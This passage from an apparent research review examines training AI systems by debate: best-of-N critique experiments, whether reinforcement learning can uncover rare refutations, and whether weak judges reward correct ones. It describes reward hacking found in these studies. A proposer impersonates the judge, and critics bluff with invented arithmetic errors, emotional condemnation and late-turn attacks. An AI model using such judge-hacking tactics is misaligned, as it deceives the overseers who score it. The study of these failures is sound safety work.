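A follow-up analysis posted in the comments separates two effects of extra critiques. Averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques makes the score steadier, and selecting the most damaging critique makes the attack stronger. Averaging had a large effect, while selection had very little except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Most of the benefit in these experiments therefore came from reducing noise in the judge's verdicts, which doesn't require finding a rare refutation.

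The choice of questions also matters. Sonnet could already solve each one some of the time, so the proposer always had a good chance of finding a correct solution in its pool. Undiscovered refutations are most dangerous when the model almost always gives the same wrong answer. The experiment deliberately excluded such questions, which was reasonable because a proposer can't select a correct answer that it never wrote.

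The null result shouldn't be dismissed altogether, though, because it held across several debaters and judges. It should lower confidence that a stronger critic would bring large gains on questions like these.

### Earlier best-of-N experiments

Two studies from 2024 used best-of-N with debaters, but they mainly measured whether the judge chose correctly. In both, the debaters mostly argued for answers they had been given.

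Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, held debates about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. For each turn, the debater wrote up to 32 arguments, and a model that imitated the judge picked the most persuasive one. To score an argument before the opponent had spoken, the researchers put a placeholder in the opponent's turn. They rated each debater's persuasiveness by its wins against other debaters, using Elo, the chess rating system.

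More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. When debaters used the best of 16 sampled arguments per turn, model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without debate. When a single adviser argued, greater persuasiveness made judges less accurate. Gains levelled off after 16 samples, though this may have been because the 32-sample runs also used a more random sampling setting. When human judges chose wrongly, the most common cause was a weak argument from the honest debater, usually a poor choice of quotations. Often the honest debater had failed to use a decisive passage in the story.

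Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and science questions. The debater model picked the most persuasive of four arguments it had generated. This raised its Elo rating but did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy, which they called "a mildly negative sign" for debate as a training method. Four samples is a very small search, and the debater had to guess what would persuade the judge, so I put little weight on this result.

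Neither study can show whether debate training would improve a proposer's answers, because a judge that is wrong fairly often can still reward right answers more than wrong ones on average, which is enough to train a proposer toward right answers. Arcadia Alignment therefore let the proposer choose its own answer and measured its accuracy directly.

### Varying search strength in image debates

A 2026 follow-up to Irving and colleagues' pixel game controlled search strength in another way. It divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge only the four that the debaters revealed. One debater named what the image showed and revealed two cells in support, then an opponent revealed two more to lower the judge's confidence. A program ranked every possible move by how well it would turn out, and each player, called a quantilizer, chose at random from the top few. Play ranges from perfect,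 when a quantilizer always takes the top move, to random, when it chooses from the whole list.

The experiment used six versions of three standard image collections to compare debate with a lone debater who revealed all four cells. The judge had learned only from randomly chosen cells. As the lone debater went from random to perfect selection, accuracy fell on all six versions, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points, because the debater found cells that fooled the judge. When the debater faced an equally strong opponent, accuracy stayed roughly level. With perfect selection, debate was 4.8 to 22.9 points more accurate than the lone debater.

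However, debate at its best was at most 2.9 points better than choosing cells at random. With random cells, the debater names whatever the judge would favour on average across all possible selections. The opponent mostly prevented the debater from exploiting the judge's rare mistakes and did little to uncover decisive evidence. Similarly, the follow-up at Arcadia Alignment found that averaging explained most of the gain. When the judges had trained on the game, no version of debate clearly beat the lone debater.

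Strengthening only the opponent made the first debater's answer slightly more accurate in nearly every case, but made the judge worse at identifying the image from the revealed cells. A stronger critic can therefore improve what the proposer learns while making individual verdicts less reliable.

These results provide little evidence about missing arguments, because the program lists every move. There are only 630 ways to choose two cells out of 36, so even a weak player considers the best pair, though it may not choose it. With language, the critic chooses from a list that the model has sampled, and the best critique may not be on it. A trainer could still vary the critic's skill at selection in the same way, by having it choose at random from the five most damaging critiques in a pool of 50, then from the top ten. This would show how much the proposer's answers depend on that skill.

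### What a pool of samples cannot reveal

Best-of-N handles each question separately, so it cannot show habits spreading from one question to another. These could be useful habits or tricks that fool the judge on almost any question, which Arcadia Alignment calls "universal judge-hacking".

Kenton and colleagues similarly argue from their 2026 training runs that the main benefit of debate emerges only over the course of training. Best-of-N can reproduce some of the accuracy loss they saw without a critic, as it did on the programming problems, but it applies much less pressure than a long training run.

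For this reason, Arcadia Alignment's claim that success with best-of-N is necessary for success with reinforcement learning seems too strong. A critic may gain nothing from choosing among its current critiques and still improve a great deal by training on thousands of questions. A good best-of-N result is encouraging, and a bad one is a reason to examine the critiques and the judge before training, but neither reliably predicts how training will turn out.

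The other limit is the size of the pool. A refutation that the model writes once in 1,000 critiques has only a 5% chance of appearing among 50. In the earlier example of a training run that samples 12,800 critiques of one answer, it would appear about 13 times. A pool with no refutations therefore sets only a loose upper bound on how common they are, and it is not a good reason to cancel a run. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning, by gradually changing what the model writes, can reach arguments that the initial model writes too rarely for even the full run to sample.

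## Refutations the starting model never produces

Most of the evidence on this question comes from models that solve problems, and very little from models that criticise solutions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts mathematics or programming problems and a program marks each attempt right or wrong. Because no judge decides the reward, these experiments show fairly cleanly what training can achieve from a given starting model.

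A language model gives every possible response some probability, however tiny, so "never" can only mean that a refutation is missing from a finite number of samples. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) calculate in *The Invisible Leash* that if 8,192 attempts contain no success, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence. The practical question is whether training can make a refutation likely enough to be sampled when it starts out so unlikely that no run would ever sample it.

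### The case that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and visual problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained model solved clearly more problems when each model had a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the starting model caught up and usually solved more.

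One of their runs trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems. These are its results on those same problems.

| Training steps | Solved at the first attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

The model became four times as likely to solve a problem on its first attempt, but the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts fell by three percentage points. On held-out problems, that share fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. Five other learning rules gave similar results.

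Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write, but adds no new ones. Two further checks support this conclusion. One trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, all of them among the 23 that its starting model had solved. For only two problems, the researchers also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the starting model, and found that they resembled what the starting model tended to write.

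If critics behave the same way, training can make a refutation much more common if the starting model writes it once in 1,000 critiques, but not if it writes it once in a billion. Training will also make some rare refutations rarer. Model size alone doesn't set this limit, though, because Yue and colleagues found that training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions raised its success rate at every number of attempts.

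### Counting the reasoning as well as the answer

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model with 1,024 attempts will sometimes reach the right one by luck. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that right answers reached through bad reasoning explain much of why the starting model catches up with the trained one as the number of attempts grows. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the reasoning is right too. They applied it to a 32-billion-parameter model before and after training, and had a smaller model check each solution several times.

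The starting model caught up with the trained model on the ordinary measure, but on the paper's own measure the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was widest on the 2025 problems, which came out after the starting model's training data cutoff. The two models performed about equally on two easier problem sets, and training did not improve results on a set with many physics problems.

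Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the solutions themselves. They checked the hardest AIME 2024 problems that each model solved and found at least one sound solution for five out of six from the starting model and four out of six from the trained one. I'd trust a careful human reader over an eight-billion-parameter grader, but six problems is a very small sample. The two findings are also compatible, because a starting model may produce a sound solution to most problems in its first thousand attempts and still do so for fewer problems than the trained model does.

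The same problem affects critics, since one that simply writes "the answer is wrong" will often be right without having refuted anything.

Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding only answers favours sound reasoning on average, if sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. The average boost to a sound solution is proportional to (1 − *p*)(α − β), where *p* is the share of solutions with sound reasoning, α is their chance of reaching the right answer, and β is the chance for unsound ones. In a debate, α and β would be the judge's average votes for sound and unsound critiques. The theorem assumes large samples that contain both successes and failures, so it doesn't apply to arguments the model never produces.

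### Training for longer

Another reply is that most RLVR runs stop too early and cover too few kinds of problem. ProRL, a 2025 recipe from Liu, Diao and colleagues, trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer on a wider mix of tasks, using several techniques to keep its responses varied. Wu and colleagues, including four of ProRL's authors, then compared the trained model with its starting model using up to 16,384 attempts. The large number of attempts proved useful on one set of graph-colouring puzzles.

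| Attempts per puzzle | Starting model | After ProRL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 88.1% |
| 16 | 4.4% | 100% |
| 256 | 28.7% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 40.6% | 100% |
| 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |

By 4,096 attempts, the starting model solves nine puzzles in ten, so it already had the skill but very rarely showed it. If we stopped at 16 attempts, training would seem to have created the skill almost from nothing. This should encourage debate trainers, because training that only sharpens existing skills can still make a very rare one common.

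Across 3,404 questions, however, a later ProRL model lost more solutions than it gained. With the same number of attempts, it solved 48 questions that its starting model missed, but missed 175 that the starting model solved. Of the 48, 39 were outside mathematics. A few gains persisted at the largest number of attempts tested. On one set of planning puzzles, the trained model still led by 49% to 35% after 16,384 attempts.

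*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two camps. It proposes that early training concentrates on what already works and may narrow the model's range, while prolonged training explores and widens it. Wu and colleagues followed a different run for 300 steps and saw something closer to the reverse. On AIME 2025, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose from 70% to 73%, then ended at 67%, but these changes amount to one problem above the starting score and one below it. On a larger set of olympiad problems, the share fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. Perhaps 300 steps is too short to reach the later stage. Longer training may help, but I wouldn't rely on it when planning a debate run.

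### When training does reach something new

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report the clearest positive result in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted puzzles from an old computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the solutions, so no model could have seen it before. Their four-billion-parameter starting model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

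Training with a pass/fail reward failed at first because every attempt scored zero, which left the model no differences in reward to learn from. The researchers then rewarded the share of test cases that each program passed. Progress stalled after about 100 steps with almost no complete solutions, but the model had improved enough for pass/fail training to work. After the switch back to pass/fail, its success rate stayed below 1% for roughly 450 steps and then climbed abruptly to almost 100%. Each step sampled 768 programs, so even a success rate of 1 in 10,000 would have produced a complete solution about every 13 steps.

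Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got past the same obstacle with outside help. They sampled 256 attempts per problem to find problems at or just beyond the model's reach, trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of them, and then ran RLVR. After three such rounds, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points above the starting models' average. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The new ideas came from the stronger model, not from reinforcement learning alone, though the help amounted to only 20 worked solutions per round.

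Without such help, models seem to stay with what they know. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled every strategy that a model had learned for doing arithmetic with relabelled numbers. A model could work forwards, which suits calculating a result, or undo the steps from the end, which suits finding an unknown. Models taught only one method levelled off at 50% to 60% on harder problems, while those taught both passed 95%, mainly by learning which method suited which problem. No model taught only one method invented the other. The model was small and the reward depended only on the final answer, so the result fits well with the stalled pass/fail runs of Sun and colleagues.

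*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that changing a few tokens can be enough for a starting model to solve problems it otherwise misses. The researchers tested a four-billion-parameter model on 120 AIME problems. RLVR raised its first-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, but with 256 attempts the model solved about 61% both before and after training, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The researchers then had the starting model write the solutions, substituting the trained model's preferred token (a word or part of one) only where the two models' first choices differed. Replacing about 4% of the tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the first-attempt gain and solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, more than the trained model solved on its own.

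The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the starting model to write "Wait" at fixed places cut its accuracy to 4.5%. Success depended on choosing the right token for the particular place. Zhang and colleagues caution that none of this proves that RLVR creates new lines of reasoning. The results do make it plausible that a critic could be one or two choices away from a refutation. In the letters problem, the rest of the refutation is easy once the critic asks when letter 9 arrives.

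As of late 2026, the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Pass/fail training mostly makes existing solutions more reliable and tends to lose a few rare ones. It can produce new solutions if something helps the model reach its first success, such as partial credit or a few worked examples. All of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and none trained a critic, so they are at most a rough guide to how a frontier debater would learn.

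### Rewards for part of a refutation

When every sample fails, the pass/fail reward in RLVR gives the model no training signal on that question. In debate, a judge who casts eight votes on each critique will seldom score all the critiques the same, so training almost always reinforces something. This helps when a half-finished refutation picks up a vote or two, but an unhelpful quibble may pick up votes too.

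Suppose refuting the answer 128 takes three habits: building a concrete case, asking when letter 9 arrives, and checking whether the solution counts the resulting order. If each habit appears independently in 2% of critiques, all three appear together in 0.02³, or 8 in a million. A pool of 50 critiques has a 0.04% chance of containing the full refutation, and a run that samples 12,800 critiques has about a 10% chance. If training rewards each habit separately until each appears independently in half of critiques, all three appear together in 0.5³, or 12.5%.

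Making even one habit more likely has a large effect. If only the first habit's probability rises to 50%, the full refutation has a probability of 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0002 per sample, and 12,800 samples would have a 92% chance of containing it at least once.

Reinforcement learning can gradually "learn to explore" behaviour that best-of-N would not produce, as Wells and colleagues put it, but their experiment doesn't measure this.

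Whether the climb happens depends on how much reward the judge gives an unfinished refutation. The earlier formula, in which the push on a critique is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, gives a rough idea. Suppose the average reward is 0.10. The full refutation gets a reward of 1, but its probability is only 8 in a million, so its push is 0.000008 × 0.9 = 0.0000072. If critiques that build a concrete case have a probability of 0.02 and an average reward of 0.15, their push is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, about 140 times as large.

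If they earn 0.08 instead, training eliminates a habit that the refutation needs. Complete refutations are too rare to prevent this. Only one in 2,500 critiques that build a concrete case also shows the other two habits, which adds about 0.0004 to the average reward.

So the judge has to score an unfinished refutation above the average critique, and a good judge may have no reason to. Suppose a critique imagines letters 2 and 5 left in the pile but puts letter 9 on top, as the solution does. It has found nothing wrong with 128, so a strict judge should give it no votes. A lenient judge might reward the attempt, but would probably reward bluffs as well. In Arcadia Alignment's tree problem, the critic that picked the right case but got the arithmetic wrong fully convinced the judge. In training, that reward would have reinforced careless arithmetic along with the very useful habit of picking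 the right case.

Other questions are a safer source of reward. On an easier problem, building a concrete case may be enough to refute the answer, so even a strict judge would give full reward. Trainers can also reward the steps deliberately if they know which ones to look for.

The 12.5% figure depends on the assumption that habits learned separately will combine, and the evidence on this is mixed. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill alone but almost always failed to carry this over to problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on separate skills did not reliably prepare a model to combine them, although training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills.

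Training on combined problems helps a lot. *Composition-RL* (2026) chained problems in pairs, so that a model needed the answer to the first before it could solve the second. On chains of three, which training had not included, a four-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after ordinary RLVR. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 78%, compared with 58%. Rewarding the final answer in a pair indirectly rewards the first answer too, because the model can hardly get the second problem right without it.

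How soon a model learns to combine skills also depends on the structure of the combination. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to combine given numbers into a target number. The models learned to join two subtasks of similar size well before they mastered long, lopsided chains. A critic may therefore learn to produce refutations in which each step depends on the last only late in training, even if it can do every step.

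A sensible precaution in debate training is to include questions that a debater can win by combining two of the habits. A model trained only on questions that need one habit probably won't combine all three on the hard ones.

### Arguments that nobody has written down

The letters problem has a published solution, and many people have surely noticed that letter 9 can arrive late. For a research question, the decisive objection may never have been written down.

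Language models are first trained to predict human text, which raises the probability of what people write and, because probabilities must add up to one, lowers the probability of everything else. An argument that nobody has written is probable only to the extent that it resembles arguments people have written. A refutation is even less likely if experts believe the false claim, because the training text then contains the claim and its defence many times but never the refutation. Published arguments also tend to leave out the failed attempts and odd hunches that led to them, so the training text contains far more finished refutations than examples of somebody looking for one.

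Yue and colleagues describe what a model inherits from human text as a double-edged sword. Without it, a model could not explore at all. If a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens wrote at random, a particular refutation of 20 tokens would come up on average once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. Human text restricts the search to responses that make sense, but also to the sort of thing people say. Most responses outside that range are nonsense and receive no reward, so training pushes the model back towards familiar patterns.

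AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games. It could learn from its first game because a Go board has only 361 points and even random play produces a winner. At the start, it was also as likely to try an unconventional move as a conventional one, so self-play could discover strategies that people had dismissed. Nobody has a way to start self-play in language from nothing, so debaters start from a trained language model. Two debaters built from the same model begin with the same conventions and the same gaps.

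The starting model can still produce a refutation that has low probability. People have often written about the technique of looking for a small counterexample, and a model trained on that text may need to generalize only slightly to apply it to a claim that nobody has yet attacked.

### The AI refutations of October and November 2026

AI models have now refuted mathematical claims that nobody had refuted before. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, so a single sufficiently fast algorithm would refute it. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each variable in a list so as to satisfy many conditions, each involving three of the variables. *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (New York Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in work released on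 October 26. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) reports that the result came with a proof checked in Lean and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), using a core algorithm that an internal Claude model had found without human input.

This is a particularly good test of whether a model can go beyond the arguments in its training data. Computer scientists had based many other results on the assumption that the hypothesis was true, and the literature contained no refutation for a model to imitate.

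On November 24, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and Lean accepted this proof as well. The conjecture concerned polyhedra, the many-dimensional relatives of cubes and pyramids. It held that the number of edges one must follow to get from any corner to any other never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the dimension and the number of faces. A disproof has to show that, for every such polynomial, some polyhedron has corners farther apart than the polynomial allows. Sophie Huiberts (November 2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the conjecture one of the two big open problems in optimisation.

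The blogger djbinder, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), looked for evidence that AI is especially good at refuting claims, as these two cases might suggest, and did not find it. Refutations were a minority within a much broader wave of AI results. Of the 100 open problems that papers mention most, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures can't show whether refuting is easier than proving, since they also depend on how many of the conjectures were false.

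These results are strong evidence against the most pessimistic view, that a model trained on human text can only repeat refutations people have already written. The narrower dispute about RLVR remains open, because one can't tell from a finished proof whether the decisive idea came from training or search. A debate trainer who samples a few dozen critiques per answer also works under very different conditions from a laboratory that concentrates its best models on one famous conjecture.

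### What the proof checker supplied

The proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Once someone has confirmed that the formal statement means what it should, a model can't win by bluffing, so it is safe to search very widely. Suppose a model writes a million refutations of a claim and exactly one is correct. Lean accepts only that one. A judge who wrongly accepts 1% of bad arguments would also accept about 10,000 incorrect refutations, and the most persuasive of these might well score higher than the correct one.

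Lean's verdict also doesn't depend on whether an argument looks plausible. A language model judge has learned from much the same text as the debaters, so it may distrust a correct argument for the same reason that they rarely produce it. The more original a refutation is, the less the judge can rely on having seen anything like it. Before October 2026, a judge who read that 3-SAT can be solved in less than exponential time would have had good reason to suspect a mistake.

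A checker can also confirm parts of an argument. A model can prove a lemma, have Lean verify the proof, and safely build on the result. Each verified piece is an intermediate success that doesn't depend on a judge's leniency. In an ordinary debate, the judge scores the critique as a whole, so a critique with a sound first half and a bad conclusion may score no higher than a bluff.

None of this makes the refutation any easier to think of, as Li and colleagues found on their hard problems.

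Debate is meant for questions that nobody can state in Lean, so a trainer can't copy the whole arrangement. But a computer can check parts of some critiques. If a critic claims that a program fails on a particular input, the trainer can run the program on that input. If the critic says that the secretary could type 5, 9, 2, a few lines of code can simulate the pile and confirm it.

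## Whether the judge rewards a correct refutation

When no program can check a critique, its reward depends entirely on the judge. Finding a refutation then achieves nothing if the judge gives more votes to something else.

Suppose a critic has only two critiques of the answer 128. A confident bluff wins 45% of the judge's votes on average, and the "5, 9, 2" refutation wins 40%. The critic has already discovered the refutation and starts out writing it 90% of the time. Its average reward is 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.405. By the earlier formula, the push on the refutation is 0.9 × (0.40 − 0.405) = −0.0045, and the push on the bluff is 0.1 × (0.45 − 0.405) = +0.0045. Training keeps making the bluff more likely until the critic writes almost nothing else, and sampling more critiques makes this outcome more certain.

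The problem is hard to spot by reading a few debates. If the judge casts eight votes on each critique, the bluff outscores the refutation in 48% of comparisons, loses in 32%, and ties in the rest. Over thousands of comparisons, that difference is enough to steer training.

Bluffing may also transfer to new questions more easily than refuting does. Kenton and colleagues found some evidence of this in the gap between rewards on training problems and rewards on new ones, which was much smaller for models trained against a judge than for models trained on correct answers. They suggest that a judge's exploitable errors are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific.

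### What the DeepMind judge rewarded

Kenton and colleagues trained a debater of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the AIME. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The debater started slightly below that level and quickly passed it, so for most of training the judge supervised a stronger model. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

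Without a critic, the proposer learned to impersonate the judge in comments it added to its solutions. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer didn't develop these tricks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

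The researchers tracked the judge's verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they are no better than chance. The coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. The rise in peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7% closed about 45% of the gap to training on correct answers. The gain is small, and the statistics somewhat overstate its certainty because they treat several solutions to the same question as independent. It is more useful that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a trainer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop a run that is about to get worse.

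All of this depended on capping the length of critiques. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs without a cap, accuracy collapsed. A likely reason is that when the critic wins whatever the proposer writes, right and wrong answers both score close to zero, so the proposer has nothing to learn from. The researchers now expect critics to hack the judge unless the rules restrain them.

Accuracy was similar with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, each enforced by a penalty that grew with the excess length. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game.

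The "5, 9, 2" refutation takes 32 words, but explaining a flaw deep inside a long proof might take a page. A critic could find such a flaw in its private scratchpad and, because of the limit, have no room to show it to the judge. Kenton and colleagues worry that the limit may be hiding this kind of substantive criticism.

Prompting the critic to be honest didn't work either. Its default prompt was to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, and it developed the same habits as a critic prompted to attack.

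The judge's ability also matters. When Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its replies to under 50 words, critics began using the bluffs and invented quotations described earlier. Letting the proposer write a rebuttal nearly restored the accuracy of the normal game, but it made no difference with the normal judge.

A stronger judge would probably help more than an extra turn, but it would not fully solve the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, without debate, using two graders. The weaker grader agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of judgments, and the stronger one on 92%. The model trained with the weaker grader peaked partway through training, while the one trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end. Even so, the stronger grader continued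 to give credit that the panel would have refused.

### Knowing that an answer is wrong and convincing the judge

Kenton and colleagues ran two tests to find out why the critic's reward had levelled off early. In both, they froze the proposer and used the correct answers to decide the critic's reward.

In one, the classification test mentioned earlier, the critic learned fairly well to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge played no part. In the other, the critic earned reward only when it led the judge to the correct verdict, and its reward rose slowly. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that the critic often recognises an error but fails to get the judge to accept it.

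The critic may detect that an answer is wrong but be unable to explain why, or it may explain the error correctly but fail to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge is the cause, because its scores may be too noisy to give a clear signal or may hardly change from its first assessment. If the scores hardly change, good and bad critiques receive nearly the same reward, and the critic learns very little from either. Kenton and colleagues didn't study these debates in detail, so the cause remains uncertain.

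With fairly little work, a trainer could test whether the judge rewards correct refutations. They could collect debates in which the critic attacked a wrong answer and lost, and have someone mark which critiques contain a correct refutation. If most do, the judge is the problem and a wider search for refutations would be wasted effort. If few do, the first step is to help the critic find them.

The rules of the game may also contribute. The judge decides whether the final answer is correct, and a flaw in the reasoning doesn't settle that, because a bad argument can reach a right answer. Even after a critic shows a flaw, the judge may still have to solve the problem itself, which is much harder than confirming the flaw. The "5, 9, 2" argument avoids this difficulty because one missing order proves the count is wrong. Critics should therefore succeed more often with refutations that contradict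 the answer directly, when such refutations exist.

### Harsh critiques and better answers

Judge hacking by critics was much worse in the runs of Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as the closest comparison to their own. The debaters, copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, argued about the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in some runs and the same model as the debaters in others. In the longer version of the game, the proposer answered the first critique and the critic then gave the final reply.

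In this version, the smaller judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution as incomplete and inadequate, in strong emotional language. It also learned to say in its opening critique that the solution appeared correct, then attack it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The larger judge's verdicts worsened in the same way, but more slowly.

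The proposer's accuracy still rose. With the smaller judge, debate did better than training a proposer alone but worse than training on correct answers. With the larger judge, all the methods gave about the same result, probably because that judge could classify nearly every solution correctly from the start.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. Each method was run only once, and Wells and colleagues had put more work into the debate prompts than into the lone proposer's. Kenton and colleagues point out that the starting model had nearly mastered these problems, and that limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens artificially weakened it. Some of the improvement may therefore be the model recovering an ability it already had.

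### Does it matter if the critic bluffs?

Kenton and colleagues reply that the critic's honesty mostly doesn't matter, because they keep only the proposer's first answer. Wells and colleagues consider a similar argument.

The reply deserves to be taken seriously because even a judge that is often wrong can train a proposer well if it accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose bluffing persuades the judge to reject 95% of wrong solutions and 90% of correct ones. The proposer still receives an average reward of 0.10 for a correct solution and 0.05 for a wrong one, so training favours correct solutions. This could explain what Wells and colleagues saw.

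More direct evidence comes from runs in which Kenton and colleagues instructed the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The critic made up arithmetic errors throughout training and the judge often believed them, yet the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as with an ordinary critic.

In these examples, the judge must tell right answers from wrong ones by itself. A bluff doesn't address a solution's real errors, so if it works better against wrong answers, that is because the judge already finds them a little less convincing. On the letters problem, the DeepMind judge approved the wrong answer, 128, unaided. If a bluff wins 45% of the votes against both 128 and the correct answer, 704, the proposer has no reason to prefer 704. If the correct solution offers more to attack because it is longer, training favours 128.

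A rising average can easily hide such questions, because the judge can tell right from wrong to some extent on most of a benchmark. The judge needs a critic on the questions where it can't, and there only a real refutation distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one. The reply is therefore reasonable for those runs, but it is a weak reason to ignore bluffing on harder questions.

Other preliminary DeepMind runs suggest that the critic's behaviour matters. Runs with a frozen critic, or with draws allowed, did no better than runs with no critic. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments, however, an ordinary critique did about as well as the most damaging of ten. The two results may be compatible, because a frozen critic can't adapt to the new tricks a proposer learns over a long run.

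### When a weak judge uses a critique

A judge can check a critic's argument or trust it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examined this in five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, without training either model. The critic read a solution and chose whether to agree with it, the proposer and critic both argued, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, only the proposer argued.

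The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. A judge that approved every solution when 60.8% were right would score 60.8% on accuracy but only 0.378 on macro-F1.

They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem independently instead of summarising what the debaters said.

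| Debater and judge | Task | Judge checks, given only the solution | Judge checks, given a critique too | Gain from debate, in macro-F1 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 94% | 97% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 78% | 100% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 98% | 100% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67% | 16% | 1.4 |
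| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 61% | 25% | −0.2 |

Debate helped the three judges that checked, mostly by making them approve fewer wrong answers. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the first pairing shrank but was still 7.3 points. The other two judges checked far less when given a critique. Training a critic against such a judge would do little to favor true objections over false ones.

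The lack of checking may not have caused the failures. In the same two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it had little to offer even a careful judge. Five pairings are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added mathematics problems, and debate beat the lone proposer in five of eight pairings. That comparison slightly overstates debate's benefit, because listening to a lone proposer can make a judge perform worse. On mathematics with the gpt-oss models, debate scored 0.746, the lone proposer 0.682, and the solution with no further argument 0.750. Debate beat the solution alone by a clear margin in only four of the eight pairings.

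The follow-up also suggests that judges often follow the critic even when they seem to be checking. For the strongest Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it got right) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions. Still, Elasky and colleagues think the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's view, even though it was prompted to verify the solution itself.

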